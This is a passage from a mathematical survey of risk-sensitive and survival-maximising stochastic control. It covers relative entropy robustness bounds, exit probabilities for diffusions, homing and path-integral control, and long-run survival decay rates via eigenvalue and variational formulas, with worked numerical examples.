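| θ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1.14 | 3.26 |
| θ = 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.83 |

Risk aversion helps a great deal if the real system is less stable than the model. At a = 1.7, the ordinary controller can't stabilise the system. The extra caution is wasted if the real system is more stable than the model.

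The guarantee is empty if an event that can actually happen has zero probability under the model, because the relative entropy is then infinite. It bounds the mean cost, not the probability of a disaster. Over a long period, even a small error in each step adds up to a large relative entropy, so the bound on the total cost grows with the horizon.

### Surviving with the wrong model

None of this protection carries over directly to a survival maximiser, whose θ is negative. Swapping the roles of the model and the truth in the helper's formula gives

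true survival probability ≥ exp( −E[H] − KL(model‖truth) ),

where E[H] is the mean hazard under the model. The bound thus favours a low mean hazard, which is not what the survival maximiser aims for.

It would be wrong to conclude that a survival maximiser who doubts the model should switch to a positive θ. Let F be the event of catastrophe, and suppose that an opponent distorts the model to make F more likely, paying 1/λ per unit of relative entropy. Applying the formula to a cost of 1 if F occurs and 0 otherwise, the outcome of the game is

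(1/λ) log( 1 + P₀(F)(exp(λ) − 1) ).

This rises with P₀(F) for any λ, so the policy with the lowest probability of catastrophe under the model is also the best against this opponent. The survival maximiser can keep the same policy and need only lower its estimate of the probability of surviving.

The argument assumes that the opponent faces the same penalty for distorting any part of any plan, but we often trust some parts of a model more than others. Take the earlier choice between a familiar option with a certain hazard of 1 and an untested one with an even chance of hazard 0 or 2. If the familiar hazard is known and the opponent can change only the odds of the untested option, the familiar option becomes safer once the opponent can use more than 0.11 units of relative entropy, which is enough to raise the probability of hazard 2 from 50% to the break-even point of 73%. If the opponent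 can also distort who dies at a given hazard, the same 0.11 units raise the probability of death from 63% to 84% for the familiar option and from 43% to 67% for the untested one, so the untested option remains better. A cautious survival maximiser therefore needs to know where the model is unreliable, which a single parameter θ can't represent.

Relative entropy is also a weak safeguard when catastrophe is rare. If the model gives a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a distortion with a relative entropy of only 0.02 can raise it to 63 in 10,000. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, use Rényi divergence to bound exponential costs when the model is wrong. This family of measures includes relative entropy as a limiting case and can give more weight to trajectories whose probability the model greatly underestimates. The published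 version, *Robust bounds on risk sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence* (2015), also applies the bounds to the probabilities of rare events.

A simple bound of this type follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

true failure probability ≤ √( E[(dQ/dP₀)²] × P₀(F) ),

where Q is the truth. If the expected squared ratio is 1.5, a modelled failure probability of 1 in 10,000 could in truth be as high as 1.2%. To keep the true risk within a fixed multiple of the modelled one, a much stronger assumption is necessary. For example, if no trajectory is more than three times as likely as the model implies, the failure probability is at most 3 in 10,000.

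## Exit probabilities and the logarithmic transformation, 1978 to 2026

Many systems change continuously rather than in steps, and the usual model for them is a diffusion. Over a short time dt, a diffusion in one dimension moves by

dX = b(X, u) dt + σ(X) dw.

The drift b is the average velocity, which the controller influences through the action u. The noise dw is Gaussian with mean zero and variance dt, and is independent of the past. With b = 0 and σ = 1, X is Brownian motion, the standard model of a dust grain's erratic path in still air. A typical noise increment has size √dt, which is far larger than dt when dt is small, so the noise affects X more than the drift does over short times.

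### The survival equation

Suppose that catastrophe strikes at rate h(x, u) while the process is inside a region, and with certainty when it reaches the region's boundary, such as the level of wealth at which an investor is insolvent. Let q(t, x) be the highest probability of surviving until time T for a process at x at time t. The probability of surviving a step of length dt is about 1 − h dt, so the multiplicative recursion becomes

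q(t, x) = max over u of (1 − h(x, u) dt) E[q(t + dt, x + dX)].

A Taylor expansion turns the expectation into q + (q_t + b q_x + ½σ² q_xx) dt, where the subscripts denote derivatives. The second derivative appears because the mean of (dX)² is about σ² dt. Cancelling q on both sides and dividing by dt gives

q_t + max over u of [ b(x, u) q_x + ½σ² q_xx − h(x, u) q ] = 0,

with q = 1 at time T and q = 0 on the fatal boundary.

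Now let W = −log q. Substituting q = exp(−W) and dividing by −q gives

W_t + min over u of [ b(x, u) W_x + ½σ² W_xx + h(x, u) − ½σ² W_x² ] = 0.

Without the last term, this would be the ordinary equation for minimising the expected accumulated hazard. The last term is itself the result of a minimisation:

−½σ² W_x² = min over v of [ σv W_x + ½v² ], with the minimum at v = −σW_x.

W is therefore the cost-to-go of an ordinary control problem with a second control v, drift b + σv, running cost h + ½v², and an infinite cost for reaching the boundary. The helper from the relative entropy formula chooses v to shift the mean of the noise.

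Fleming's *Exit Probabilities and Optimal Stochastic Control* (1978) used this transformation to study where and when a diffusion leaves a region. The idea of taking logarithms was older, and Fleming credits Hopf with using it to solve Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow. Fleming's diffusion had no real controls, only the fictitious v. To find the probability of leaving through a chosen part of the boundary, Fleming penalized leaving through any other part and let the penalty grow without limit.

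### Steering a process and selecting its survivors

Consider Brownian motion that starts midway between −1 and 1, with fatal endpoints, no hazard inside and no real controls. If s is the time remaining, the survival equation reduces to q_s = ½q_xx. The function cos(πx/2) exp(−π²s/8) solves this equation and vanishes at both endpoints. It doesn't equal 1 at s = 0, so the full solution also includes waves of shorter wavelength, which die out much faster. From the midpoint,

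q = (4/π) [ exp(−π²s/8) − (1/3) exp(−9π²s/8) + (1/5) exp(−25π²s/8) − … ].

For one unit of time, the first term contributes 0.3708 and the second −0.000006, so the process survives with probability 0.371. The first term alone cannot be used for short times, because at s = 0.1 it is 1.13, while the true probability is 0.997.

The helper's control here is v = q_x/q. When much time remains, it is close to

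−(π/2) tan(πx/2),

which is the drift of the process conditioned to survive for ever. At the centre it is zero. Halfway to the edge it is 1.57 towards the centre, and close to the edge it is roughly 1 divided by the remaining distance. The conditioned process spends 82% of its time in the middle half of the interval.

This drift towards the centre reflects a selection effect. Of 10,000 unsteered paths, about 3,700 survive for one unit of time, and those survivors look as if they had been steered away from the edges.

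Real steering changes how many paths survive. If a controller can push the process at a velocity of at most 1, the best policy is always to push towards the centre at full strength, because the survival probability falls with distance from the centre. This raises the probability of surviving one unit of time from 0.371 to 0.669, and of surviving 10 units from about 6 in a million to about 7 in a thousand.

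Halfway to the edge, the paths of the steered process that will survive for a long time drift inwards at a velocity of 2. The controller supplies 1 of this and selection accounts for the other 1. Someone who looked only at survivors would think the controller was pushing twice as hard as it was.

### Avoiding part of the boundary at least energy

A controller can use the drift of the conditioned process when the control is unbounded but the process must never leave through a forbidden part of the boundary. Day (1980), in *On a stochastic control problem with exit constraints*, sought the least quadratic control effort that satisfies this constraint and found that it is given by the logarithm of an exit probability.

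The result follows from a bound on relative entropy. Let A be the event that the process avoids the forbidden part, and let P₀(A) be its probability without steering. Any acceptable steering gives A probability 1, so the relative entropy of the steered distribution from the unsteered one is at least −log P₀(A), with equality only for the unsteered process conditioned on A. This relative entropy equals the mean energy, E[∫½v² dt], so the least energy is −log P₀(A) and the best drift is that of the conditioned process.

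For example, suppose Brownian motion starts at ¼ and must reach 1 without touching 0. If it isn't steered, it succeeds with probability ¼, so the least energy is log 4, or about 1.39. The best drift at x is 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0.

Day assumed a bounded region with a smooth boundary, noise in every direction, and no deadline. De Angelis and Ekström (2026), in *A Class of Stochastic Control Problems with State Constraints*, published in March 2026, solve a version with a fixed deadline. The forbidden set can move over time or exist only at certain moments, its boundary need not be smooth, and there can be a running cost that depends on the position. They count energy as v² instead of ½v², so their minimum cost is −2 log u, where u is the unsteered process's probability of avoiding the set, weighted by the exponential of the other costs. (Their general formula for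 the control has a stray factor of −½, which their proofs and examples omit.)

The main technical difficulty for De Angelis and Ekström is that the best control grows without limit near the forbidden set, so standard theorems do not guarantee that the controlled process exists. They first follow the process until u falls to a small positive level. They show that the mean energy used by then is below a fixed bound, however small the level is, and then extend the solution to the deadline. The resulting control responds only to the noise that has actually occurred. This is a stronger result than that of an earlier approach by Fuhrman, which shows that some random process with the right distribution exists.

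Three of their examples use Brownian motion, and their formulas give these costs in their units:

- A process that starts at −1.5 and must be positive at time 1 has an unsteered success probability of 0.067, so the least cost is 5.4.
- A process that starts at 0.2 and must stay positive until time 1 succeeds with probability 0.159, so the least cost is 3.7.
- A process that starts at 0 and must be outside the interval from −2 to 2 at time 0.2 succeeds with probability 0.000008, so the least cost is 23.5. By symmetry the best initial push is zero, and the noise decides which way round the obstacle the process goes.

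A requirement that the unsteered process meets with probability zero, such as hitting one exact point at the deadline, would take infinite energy.

### Small noise and the return of the opponent

Fleming's main interest was in systems with little noise, which fail rarely. Suppose that a spring pulls the process towards 0:

dX = −X dt + √ε dw,

where ε is small and the process fails on reaching −1 or 1. For the process to follow a path with velocity −x + v, the noise has to supply v. The probability of this is roughly exp(−energy/ε), where the energy is the integral of ½v² along the path. The cheapest way out is to move outwards exactly as fast as the spring would pull the process back, which requires v = 2x and a total energy of 1. The mean time to failure therefore grows roughly as exp(1/ε).

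Estimates of this kind go back to Ventcel and Freidlin, and Fleming gave a new proof using control theory. The proof first covers regions that the noiseless system always leaves within a bounded time. If the region contains a resting point such as 0, Fleming removes a small neighbourhood of that point and applies the first result to the rest. As the noise vanishes, the process almost always leaves near the boundary points that take the least energy to reach.

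If the controller can push the process with a velocity of up to ½, pushing inwards at full strength doubles the energy needed to escape, from 1 to 2. At ε = 0.1, this raises the mean time to failure starting from 0 from about 6,500 to about 29 million. The exponentials alone give 22,000 and 485 million, so they are not reliable estimates of the actual times. Day's *Mathematical Approaches to the Problem of Noise-Induced Exit* surveys methods for finding the missing factors, and for working out how often the process leaves through each of several exits that require equal energy.

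With a controller present, the limit is a game. Let p be the lowest achievable probability of failure, and let J = −ε log p. If there is no hazard inside the region, the same substitution as before gives

J_t + max over u of min over v of [ (b + σv) J_x + ½v² ] + ½εσ² J_xx = 0.

The second control now belongs to an opponent who tries to force the process out with as little effort as possible, while the controller tries to maximize the effort required. Fleming (1978), in *Optimal Control of Markov Diffusion Processes*, reports a result with Tsai that, as the noise vanishes, J tends to the lower value of a deterministic game of this kind.

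Here v belongs to an opponent, whereas in the survival equation it belonged to a helper, because J is the logarithm of the probability of failure and W is that of survival. The helper's v describes how the system survives, and the opponent's describes how it fails. The same policy maximises the probability of survival in both descriptions, so when failures are rare, maximising that probability amounts to defending against the attack that requires the least effort.

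Several authors have replaced the fixed deadline with a criterion based on the time τ at which the process escapes. *An escape time criterion for queueing networks* (2005) studies a criterion that gives extra weight to early escapes, to prevent buffers from overflowing in communication networks. A natural choice is to minimise E[exp(−cτ)] for some c > 0. A system that fails at time 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise at time 200 has a mean lifetime of about 180, compared with 100 for a system that always fails at time 100. But with c = 0.05, E[exp(−cτ)] is 0.095 for the first system and 0.007 for the second, so the second is better by this criterion.

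E[exp(−cτ)] is also the probability of failing before an independent, exponentially distributed deadline with mean 1/c, so minimising it maximises the probability of surviving to that deadline. The controller is risk-averse in its lifetime but risk-seeking in its accumulated hazard, so calling a survival maximiser risk-seeking is ambiguous unless the quantity is specified.

The small-noise limit of these problems is again a game, in which one player tries to keep the process in a region and the other tries to force it out. Befekadu and Antsaklis describe this game in *On the risk-sensitive escape control for diffusion processes* for a chain of linked systems in which noise enters only the first. They cite earlier work by Dupuis and McEneaney, who used partial differential equations, and by Boué and Dupuis, who allowed noise that does not act in every direction in *Risk-sensitive and robust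 escape control for degenerate diffusion processes* (2001).

Cho and Kasa (2014), in *An escape time interpretation of robust control*, study a policymaker who knows the correct model and incurs costs only if the economy crosses a critical threshold. The best policy still comes from a standard robust control problem, so cautious behaviour is not proof that a policymaker distrusts the model.

The same limit applies to the highest level that a process reaches. In *Max-plus Stochastic Control and Risk-sensitivity*, Fleming, Kaise and Sheu (2009) consider an opponent who maximises the highest running cost along the path minus the energy used. In the spring example, raising the process from 0 to x takes energy x². If the running cost at x is x, the opponent maximises x − x² by raising the process to ½, for a net gain of ¼.

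### Homing problems

In 1970, Whittle and Gait studied what they called homing, in which the controller steers a process until it enters a given set and then pays a cost that depends on where and when it arrives. Lefebvre (2004), in *A Homing Problem for Diffusion Processes with Control-Dependent Variance*, states Whittle's later version of the result. The process has drift a + bu and noise variance v per unit of time, and the controller pays ½ku² per unit of time and a final cost K. If the unsteered process is certain to arrive eventually, and v = αb²/k for some constant α, then the lowest expected cost F satisfies

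exp(−F/α) = E[exp(−K/α)],

where the expectation is over the unsteered process. The controller can therefore find the best policy by studying a process with no controls at all.

The controller can also receive a reward for staying out of the stopping set. On the same interval from −1 to 1, let the reward be r per unit of time inside, minus ½u² per unit of time for the energy used in steering. Without steering, a process that starts at the midpoint stays inside for one unit of time on average, so its expected reward is 1 when r = 1. The best steering raises the expected reward, net of energy, to log E[exp(rτ)], where τ is the exit time without steering. From the midpoint, this equals −log cos √(2r), or 1.86 at r = 1.

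As r approaches π²/8 (about 1.23), the value grows to infinity. Staying inside forever takes an average energy of π²/8 per unit of time, so when r is above this limit, the controller can accumulate unlimited net reward. Just below the limit, the best push is very close to −(π/2) tan(πx/2), the drift of the process conditioned to survive forever.

Kuhn (1985), in *The risk-sensitive homing problem*, showed that the reduction to an unsteered process still works with a risk-sensitive criterion. For θ below 1, the limit on the reward in the interval example becomes π²/(8(1 − θ)). At θ = −1 the limit is only about 0.62, because a risk-seeking controller gives great weight to very long lifetimes.

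The reduction does not carry over to discrete time, and Lefebvre and Kounta (2013), in *Discrete homing problems*, solve the control problem directly for some random walks. In one, the walk moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the controller can add a further step of 1 in either direction for a penalty of 1. The controller earns a reward for each step that the walk stays strictly between −k and k. Lefebvre and Kounta conclude that the controller should do nothing if the reward is below 1, but this is wrong in general. With k = 3, a reward of ½ and the walk at 2, the controller earns 2.5 on average by doing nothing, but an average of 3 after the penalty by adding one step towards the centre and then doing nothing.

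### Solving the equation by simulating trajectories

Solving these equations on a grid becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows, because a grid with 100 points in each direction has a million points in three dimensions and 10^12 in six. Path-integral control avoids the grid by simulating trajectories. In *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control*, Patil (2025) traces the method to work by Itami in the early 2000s and to Kappen, who in 2005 identified a class of noisy control problems that the method solves exactly.

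The method needs a link between noise and control costs. Suppose that the drift is b + gu, the noise variance is σ², and the running cost is ½ku² + c(x). Choosing the best u adds −½(g²/k) J_x² to the equation for the cost-to-go J. If J = −λ log Z, the second derivative of J contributes a squared term with the opposite sign, and the two cancel if

σ² = λg²/k.

The equation for Z is then linear, and its solution is an average over unsteered trajectories:

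Z = E[exp(−C₀/λ)],

where C₀ is the total cost excluding the cost of control. The program simulates many trajectories, weights each by exp(−C₀/λ), and averages the weights. Trajectories that enter a forbidden set get a weight of zero.

In one dimension with constant coefficients, a suitable λ always exists. In higher dimensions the condition is restrictive, because the penalty on control must be smaller in directions with more noise, and there can be no noise in directions that the controller cannot influence. If the noise variance is four times as large in one direction as in another, and the controls act equally strongly in both, then the penalty in the noisier direction must be a quarter as large. An aircraft in a crosswind need not satisfy this condition. Patil notes that some practical versions of the method use approximations when the condition fails, but that nobody has removed the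 restriction satisfactorily.

Simulation is also unreliable when survival is rare. In the interval example, 10,000 trajectories estimate the survival probability over one unit of time with a standard error of about 0.005, but over 10 units, a simulation of that size will usually contain no survivors. Checking the position only every 0.01 units of time also misses brief trips across the boundary, which raises the one-unit estimate from 0.37 to about 0.42.

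*Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* extends the method to the exponential criterion under the same condition. One only has to replace λ with

λ/(1 − λθ).

This solves some survival problems directly. Suppose that pushing the process in the interval adds a hazard of ½u². Maximising survival then corresponds to θ = −1, which changes λ from 1 to ½. The best survival probability over one unit of time is therefore the square root of 0.371, or 0.609, and the best push is half the drift of the conditioned process.

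In a simulated test, a region with a final cost of −10 lay next to one with a final cost of 10. Controllers with larger θ had higher typical costs but fewer very bad outcomes. The paper also covers the case of two equally good targets, at −1 and 1. With unit noise, the best policy is to steer towards the middle until one unit of time remains and only then commit to a target, because until then the noise may move the process closer to one of them without any control effort. When the reward for hitting a target is large, the time at which to commit does not depend on θ.

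Patil applies the method to a controller that minimises its costs while keeping the probability of leaving a safe region below a given limit. Many earlier methods bounded this probability by adding up the risks at separate times, which counts some failures more than once and makes the controller too cautious. Patil instead adds a penalty η for leaving the region. The algorithm raises η when the probability of failure is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. It estimates this probability by reweighting trajectories of the uncontrolled system. Assuming that the failure probability varies continuously with η, Patil proves that the right penalty gives the exact solution. Patil also tests the method on simulated vehicles, including a car.

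In the interval example, the penalty and the energy have simple formulas. The table gives them for one unit of time.

| Allowed probability of leaving | Penalty η | Mean energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.629 (no steering) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.38 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 2.73 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 5.12 | 0.93 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.99 |

Eliminating the risk takes about 60% more energy than allowing a 10% risk, but only about 7% more than allowing a 1% risk. The increases are this small only because there is no limit on how hard the controller can push near the edge.

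## Long horizons: growth rates and the slowest decay of survival

As the horizon grows, the probability of survival often tends to zero under every policy. In the wait-or-repair example, where the controller of a strained system can either wait or attempt a risky repair, the system fails with probability at least 0.01 in every period, whatever the controller does. Its chance of lasting T periods is therefore at most 0.99^T, which is about 1 in 23,000 for T = 1,000. The chance of surviving forever is zero under every policy, so a controller who maximised it would be indifferent between them.

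The policies still differ in how fast the survival probability falls. The decay rate is the limit of

−(1/T) log P(survive T periods)

as T grows, and the controller looks for the policy with the lowest one. If there are finitely many states, survival forever is possible only if the controller can reach a set of safe states and stay there without any risk. The decay rate is then zero, and the controller should maximise the chance of reaching such a set.

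### Eigenvalues and survivors

Fix a stationary policy, and let A be its matrix of transition probabilities among the safe states. The rows of A add up to less than 1, because some of the probability goes to failure. Each extra period multiplies the list of survival probabilities by A, so with T periods left the list is A^T applied to a column of ones. Suppose that every safe state can lead to every other, and that the chain does not move in a fixed cycle. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, A then has a positive eigenvalue λ that is larger in size than all the others. Its powers come to dominate, and

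P(survive T periods from x) ≈ ψ(x) λ^T.

The decay rate is therefore −log λ.

If the controller always waits, the rows of A are (0.90, 0.09) for a normal system and (0.15, 0.80) for a strained one. The eigenvalues solve λ² − 1.70λ + 0.7065 = 0, so they are 0.9765 and 0.7235. If the controller always repairs, the eigenvalues are 0.9821 and −0.032.

| | Always wait | Always repair |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue λ | 0.9765 | 0.9821 |
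| Decay rate | 0.0238 | 0.0181 |
| ψ(strained)/ψ(normal) | 0.850 | 0.912 |
| Share of survivors that are strained | 34% | 9% |
| Chance of surviving 100 periods from normal | 0.098 | 0.165 |
| Chance of surviving 500 periods from normal | 0.000007 | 0.00012 |

The function ψ is the right eigenvector of A, so Aψ = λψ. It measures the relative worth of each starting state. Under the repair policy, a strained system is 91.2% as likely as a normal one to survive any long horizon.

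The left eigenvector ν satisfies νA = λν. Scaled to sum to 1, it gives the distribution of states among systems that have survived a long time, regardless of where they started. Under the waiting policy, 66% of these survivors are normal and 34% are strained. Their average probability of failing in the next period is 0.66 × 0.01 + 0.34 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0235, which is 1 − λ. Repairing is twice as dangerous as waiting in the period when it happens, but it leaves so few survivors strained that the average risk across all survivors is only 0.0179.

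The best plan for a finite horizon is to repair until two periods remain and then wait. For long horizons, this gives a chance of survival about 0.6% higher, in relative terms, than constant repair does. This relative gain does not grow with the horizon, so it does not change the decay rate.

The decay rate of survival can be far below the mean hazard if danger comes in long phases. Suppose a system alternates between a calm phase with no hazard and a dangerous phase with a hazard of 0.2 per period, and changes phase with probability 0.01 each period. The long-run mean hazard is 0.1, but the decay rate is only 0.0096, because most surviving systems have stayed in the calm phase. A system that is equally likely to start in either phase survives 100 periods with probability 0.21. With a constant hazard of 0.09, the probability is 0.0001. A controller who minimised the mean hazard would therefore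 choose the constant hazard, even though it makes survival over 100 periods much less likely.

### The eigenvalue equation and policy iteration

For the exponential criterion in general, the controller looks for a number λ and a positive function ψ such that

λψ(x) = opt over u of exp(θc(x, u)) E[ψ(next state)].

As in the finite-horizon recursion, "opt" is the minimum for θ above 0 and the maximum for θ below 0, which includes survival (θ = −1). The criterion per period is (1/θ) log λ.

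A solution bounds the probability of survival under every policy, including those that use the whole past. Under any policy, the expected value of ψ, counted as zero after a failure, is multiplied by at most λ each period. In the example, with ψ scaled to 1 for a normal system, ψ is never below 0.912. A system that starts normal therefore survives T periods with probability at most 0.9821^T/0.912, and no policy has a lower decay rate than constant repair.

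Howard and Matheson's policy iteration finds the solution in two alternating steps:

1. Compute λ and ψ for the current stationary policy.
2. In each state, switch to the action with the best value of exp(θc(x, u)) E[ψ(next state)], and keep the current action if there is a tie.

The method starts with a policy of always waiting, for which ψ is 1 in the normal state and 0.850 in the strained state. In the strained state, waiting gives 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.850 = 0.830, and repairing gives 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.850 = 0.892. Repairing gives the higher value, so the controller switches to it and computes ψ again. Repairing is still better with the new ψ, so the method stops.

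To see why each switch helps, let A′ be the matrix of the new policy, λ′ its largest eigenvalue and ν′ its distribution of survivors. After the switch, A′ψ is at least λψ in every state and larger in at least one. Averaging both sides over ν′ replaces A′ with λ′, and ν′ gives every state positive weight, so λ′ is larger than λ. Since the eigenvalue rises with each switch, no policy can recur, and there are only finitely many stationary policies, so the method ends.

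An approximate ψ also gives bounds on λ. For any positive function f, the right-hand side of the eigenvalue equation can be applied to f and the result divided by f in each state. The optimal λ lies between the smallest and largest of these ratios. This is the Collatz–Wielandt formula, which *Risk-Sensitive Control and an Abstract Collatz-Wielandt Formula* (Arapostathis, Borkar and Suresh Kumar, 2013) applies to controlled diffusions. In the example, dividing the best survival probabilities for four periods by those for three gives 0.9820 for a normal system and 0.9827 for a strained one, so four steps of the finite-horizon recursion locate λ to within 0.001.

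Computing an eigenvector exactly takes a lot of computation when there are many states. Modified policy iteration instead applies the current policy's recursion a fixed number of times before the controller reconsiders the actions. If the controller starts from a column of ones, waiting looks better in the strained state, with a value of 0.95 against 0.90 for repairing. After the controller applies the waiting policy three times, the ratio of the strained value to the normal one has fallen to 0.909. Repairing is better whenever this ratio is below 0.933, so the controller switches to the optimal policy without solving an eigenvalue problem. Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023) proved in *Modified Policy Iteration for Exponential Cost Risk Sensitive MDPs* that the method converges for finite state and action spaces.

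### When the rate depends on the starting state

Howard and Matheson assumed that, under every stationary policy, each state can lead to every other and the chain has no fixed cycle. Biswas and Borkar report that the eigenvalue equation does not require the second assumption. Under the first alone, the equation has a solution that is unique up to the scale of ψ, the optimal rate is the same from every starting state, and any policy that picks an action that is optimal in the equation for each state is optimal.

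Under the exponential criterion, states that the process eventually leaves for good can affect the long-run result, although they do not affect the ordinary average cost. Suppose a process in state A stays there with probability ½ each period, at a cost of 1, and otherwise moves to state B, where it stays forever at no cost. Its long-run mean cost per period is zero from either state. But the chance of spending all T periods in A is about 2^−T, and those trajectories contribute about exp(θT) 2^−T to the expected exponential. If θ is above log 2, or 0.69, this contribution grows without limit. At θ = 1, the criterion is 0.31 per period starting from A and 0 starting from B.

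Biswas and Borkar show that, for an uncontrolled finite chain, the rate is the same from every starting state and for every cost function if and only if the chain has a single class of states that it never leaves, and it is certain to enter that class within a fixed number of periods. The example fails this condition because the process can stay in A for any length of time.

When the chain splits into several classes, the class with the fastest exponential growth determines the rate, however unlikely the process is to enter it. For a risk-averse controller, this is the worst class the process might enter. For a survival maximiser, it is the best one, which can lead to absurd choices. Suppose one action always leads to a region where the system survives each period with probability 0.98. Another action kills the system at once with probability 0.99, and otherwise leads to a region where it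 survives each period with probability 0.99. The second region has the lower decay rate, so minimising the decay rate means choosing the second action, despite its 99% chance of immediate death. That action gives the better chance of survival only for horizons beyond 453 periods, and by then both chances are about 1 in 10,000.

Arapostathis and Borkar (2019), in *'Controlled' versions of the Collatz–Wielandt and Donsker–Varadhan formulae*, give equations for maximising rewards when the chain splits in this way. Each state has its own growth factor Λ(x) and value Φ(x), which satisfy the usual eigenvalue equation. A further equation makes Λ(x) a weighted average of the growth factors of the possible next states. These equations do not cover every case. If we treat the cost as a reward in the example with states A and B, they would require both states to have the same Λ, but the true growth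 factors at θ = 1 are e/2 and 1. The paper lists the corresponding equations for costs as an open problem.

### Infinitely many states

The probability of survival need not decay exponentially if there are infinitely many states. Consider a walk on the whole numbers that starts at 1, moves up or down by 1 each period, and dies at 0. If up and down are equally likely, the chance of surviving T periods is about 0.8/√T, so the exponential decay rate is zero even though the walk is certain to die eventually.

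The eigenvalue equation can also have too many solutions. If the walk moves up with probability 0.4 and down with probability 0.6, its survival probability falls as 0.9798^T, apart from a factor that is a power of T. But the equation has a positive solution ψ for every λ from 0.9798 upwards, including λ = 1. The smallest such λ gives the correct decay rate. Arapostathis and Borkar define the generalised principal eigenvalue in a similar way for diffusions on unbounded spaces.

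Existence theorems for infinite state spaces need a guarantee that the process won't drift off to infinity. One theorem that Biswas and Borkar survey assumes that costs are bounded and that the process reaches some fixed state within K periods on average, from any starting state and under every stationary policy. The eigenvalue equation then has a solution if θ is close enough to zero. For K = 10 and costs of at most 1, the theorem covers θ only up to 0.0043.

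For diffusions, the requirements depend on whether the controller maximises a reward or minimises a cost. If the reward far from the centre stays well below the optimal growth rate, the controller does not benefit from letting the process wander there, and Arapostathis and Borkar obtain a unique eigenfunction. A cost that is only bounded below does not discourage instability in this way, so for minimisation they assume that the process is stable under every control.

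### The Donsker–Varadhan formula and its controlled version

The relative entropy formula for a single gamble has a long-run version, named after Donsker and Varadhan. For survival under a fixed policy, it reads

decay rate = min over alternative chains of [ mean hazard + relative entropy per period ].

The alternative chains move only among safe states, and their relative entropy is measured from the original chain's moves conditional on staying safe. Both terms are averages over the alternative chain's long-run distribution. For a general non-negative matrix, let κ(x) be the sum of row x, and divide each row by its sum to obtain transition probabilities p. Then

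log λ = max over π and p̃ of Σ_x π(x) [ log κ(x) − KL(p̃(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)) ],

where π is a stationary distribution of the chain p̃. (Arapostathis and Borkar's overview prints κ instead of log κ.)

Under the repair policy, the best alternative chain has a mean hazard of 0.01776 and a relative entropy of 0.00032 per period, which add up to the decay rate of 0.0181. This chain describes the middle of a long surviving trajectory. Under the waiting policy, such a trajectory is in the strained state 30% of the time in its middle, while 34% of survivors are strained at the end. The share is higher at the end because systems strained then have not yet had to survive the consequences.

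Anantharam and Borkar (2015), in *A variational formula for risk-sensitive reward*, extended the formula to controlled chains. Let η(x, u, y) be the long-run frequency with which the process is in state x, the controller chooses u, and the next state is y. Write η(y|x, u) for the resulting frequency of y given x and u. For a reward r per period, the best growth rate of E[exp(total reward)] is

log λ = max over η of Σ η(x, u, y) [ r(x, u, y) − log( η(y|x, u)/p(y|x, u) ) ].

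The frequencies must balance, meaning the process enters each state as often as it leaves it. Maximising over η determines the policy and the alternative chain together.

The proof starts from the Collatz–Wielandt formula with f = exp(g):

log λ = min over g of max over x and u of log Σ_y p(y|x, u) exp( r(x, u, y) + g(y) − g(x) ).

The relative entropy formula expresses the logarithm as a maximum over distributions η of the mean of r(x, u, y) + g(y) − g(x), minus a relative entropy. A minimax theorem then allows the minimum over g and the maximum over η to be swapped. If x and y have different frequencies under η, some choice of g makes the mean of g(y) − g(x) arbitrarily negative. The maximum can therefore be restricted to those η under which x and y have the same frequencies, and for these the mean of g(y) − g(x) is zero.

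Anantharam and Borkar prove the result for compact state and action spaces, and apply it to the slowest possible exit from a safe set. They also use the formula to count paths through a graph. For example, the number of sequences of n coin tosses without two heads in a row grows as 1.618^n. If two heads in a row are a catastrophe, the probability of avoiding it over n tosses of a fair coin therefore falls as 0.809^n. *A variational characterization of the risk-sensitive average reward for controlled diffusions* (2019) extends the formula to diffusions on unbounded spaces.

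On unbounded spaces, frequencies can satisfy the balance equation without being the long-run frequencies of the process. Arapostathis and Borkar give the example of a diffusion with drift exp(x²/2) − x and noise variance 2 per unit of time. The standard Gaussian density satisfies the balance equation, but the process reaches infinity in finite time and so has no long-run distribution.

### Why rewards and costs lead to different problems

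The controlled formula makes reward maximisation a concave problem, since the balance conditions are linear in η and the objective is concave because relative entropy is convex. A mixture of two sets of frequencies that satisfy the balance conditions therefore also satisfies them, and its objective value is at least the weighted average of the two original values. Any local maximum is also a global one, and standard optimisation software can find it.

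An older approach takes logarithms of the eigenvalue equation and treats the controller and the helper as a team with the same objective, each choosing without knowing what the other has picked. This restriction makes the problem harder because the set of possible joint choices is not convex. For example, if each can play left or right, they cannot produce an even mixture of "both left" and "both right" without coordinating. Anantharam and Borkar avoid this difficulty by letting the distribution of the next state depend on the action.

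The problem also becomes a linear program if the choice of an alternative distribution is treated as part of the controller's action. Each action then earns the reward minus the relative entropy of the chosen distribution, and the aim is to maximize the ordinary long-run average. The linear program has infinitely many constraints, one for each state, action and distribution, but the best distribution has an explicit formula. It is proportional to p(y|x, u) exp(r(x, u, y)) ψ(y).

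For cost minimisation, the relative entropy formula introduces an opponent who maximises while the controller minimises. The result is a game, and its value is a minimum of maxima instead of a single maximum. The difference also appears in the Collatz–Wielandt formula. To show that no policy's growth rate exceeds log λ, one needs a function g for which

log Σ_y p(y|x, u) exp( r(x, u, y) + g(y) − g(x) ) ≤ log λ

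in every state and for every action. Each of these conditions defines a convex set of functions g, and so do all of them together. To show that some policy keeps the growth of an exponential cost below log λ, the condition needs to hold for only one action in each state. Allowing a choice of action gives a union of convex sets, which need not be convex.

Changing the sign of the reward therefore does not turn one problem into the other. The long-run rates also differ in the system with calm and dangerous phases, where E[exp(−H)] falls at a rate of only 0.0096 per period while E[exp(H)] grows at a rate of 0.190.

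Policy iteration works for both signs, so cost minimisation on a small finite chain poses no practical difficulty. The concave form has a greater advantage when the state space is too large to compute exact eigenvectors, or when the controller faces further constraints.

### Postponing collapse

Survival is usually not a controller's only objective. Borkar describes a problem from joint work with Filar, under the title "Postponing collapse", in which the controller maximises the average reward subject to a limit on the decay rate. This is the long-run counterpart of requiring a minimum probability of survival over T periods.

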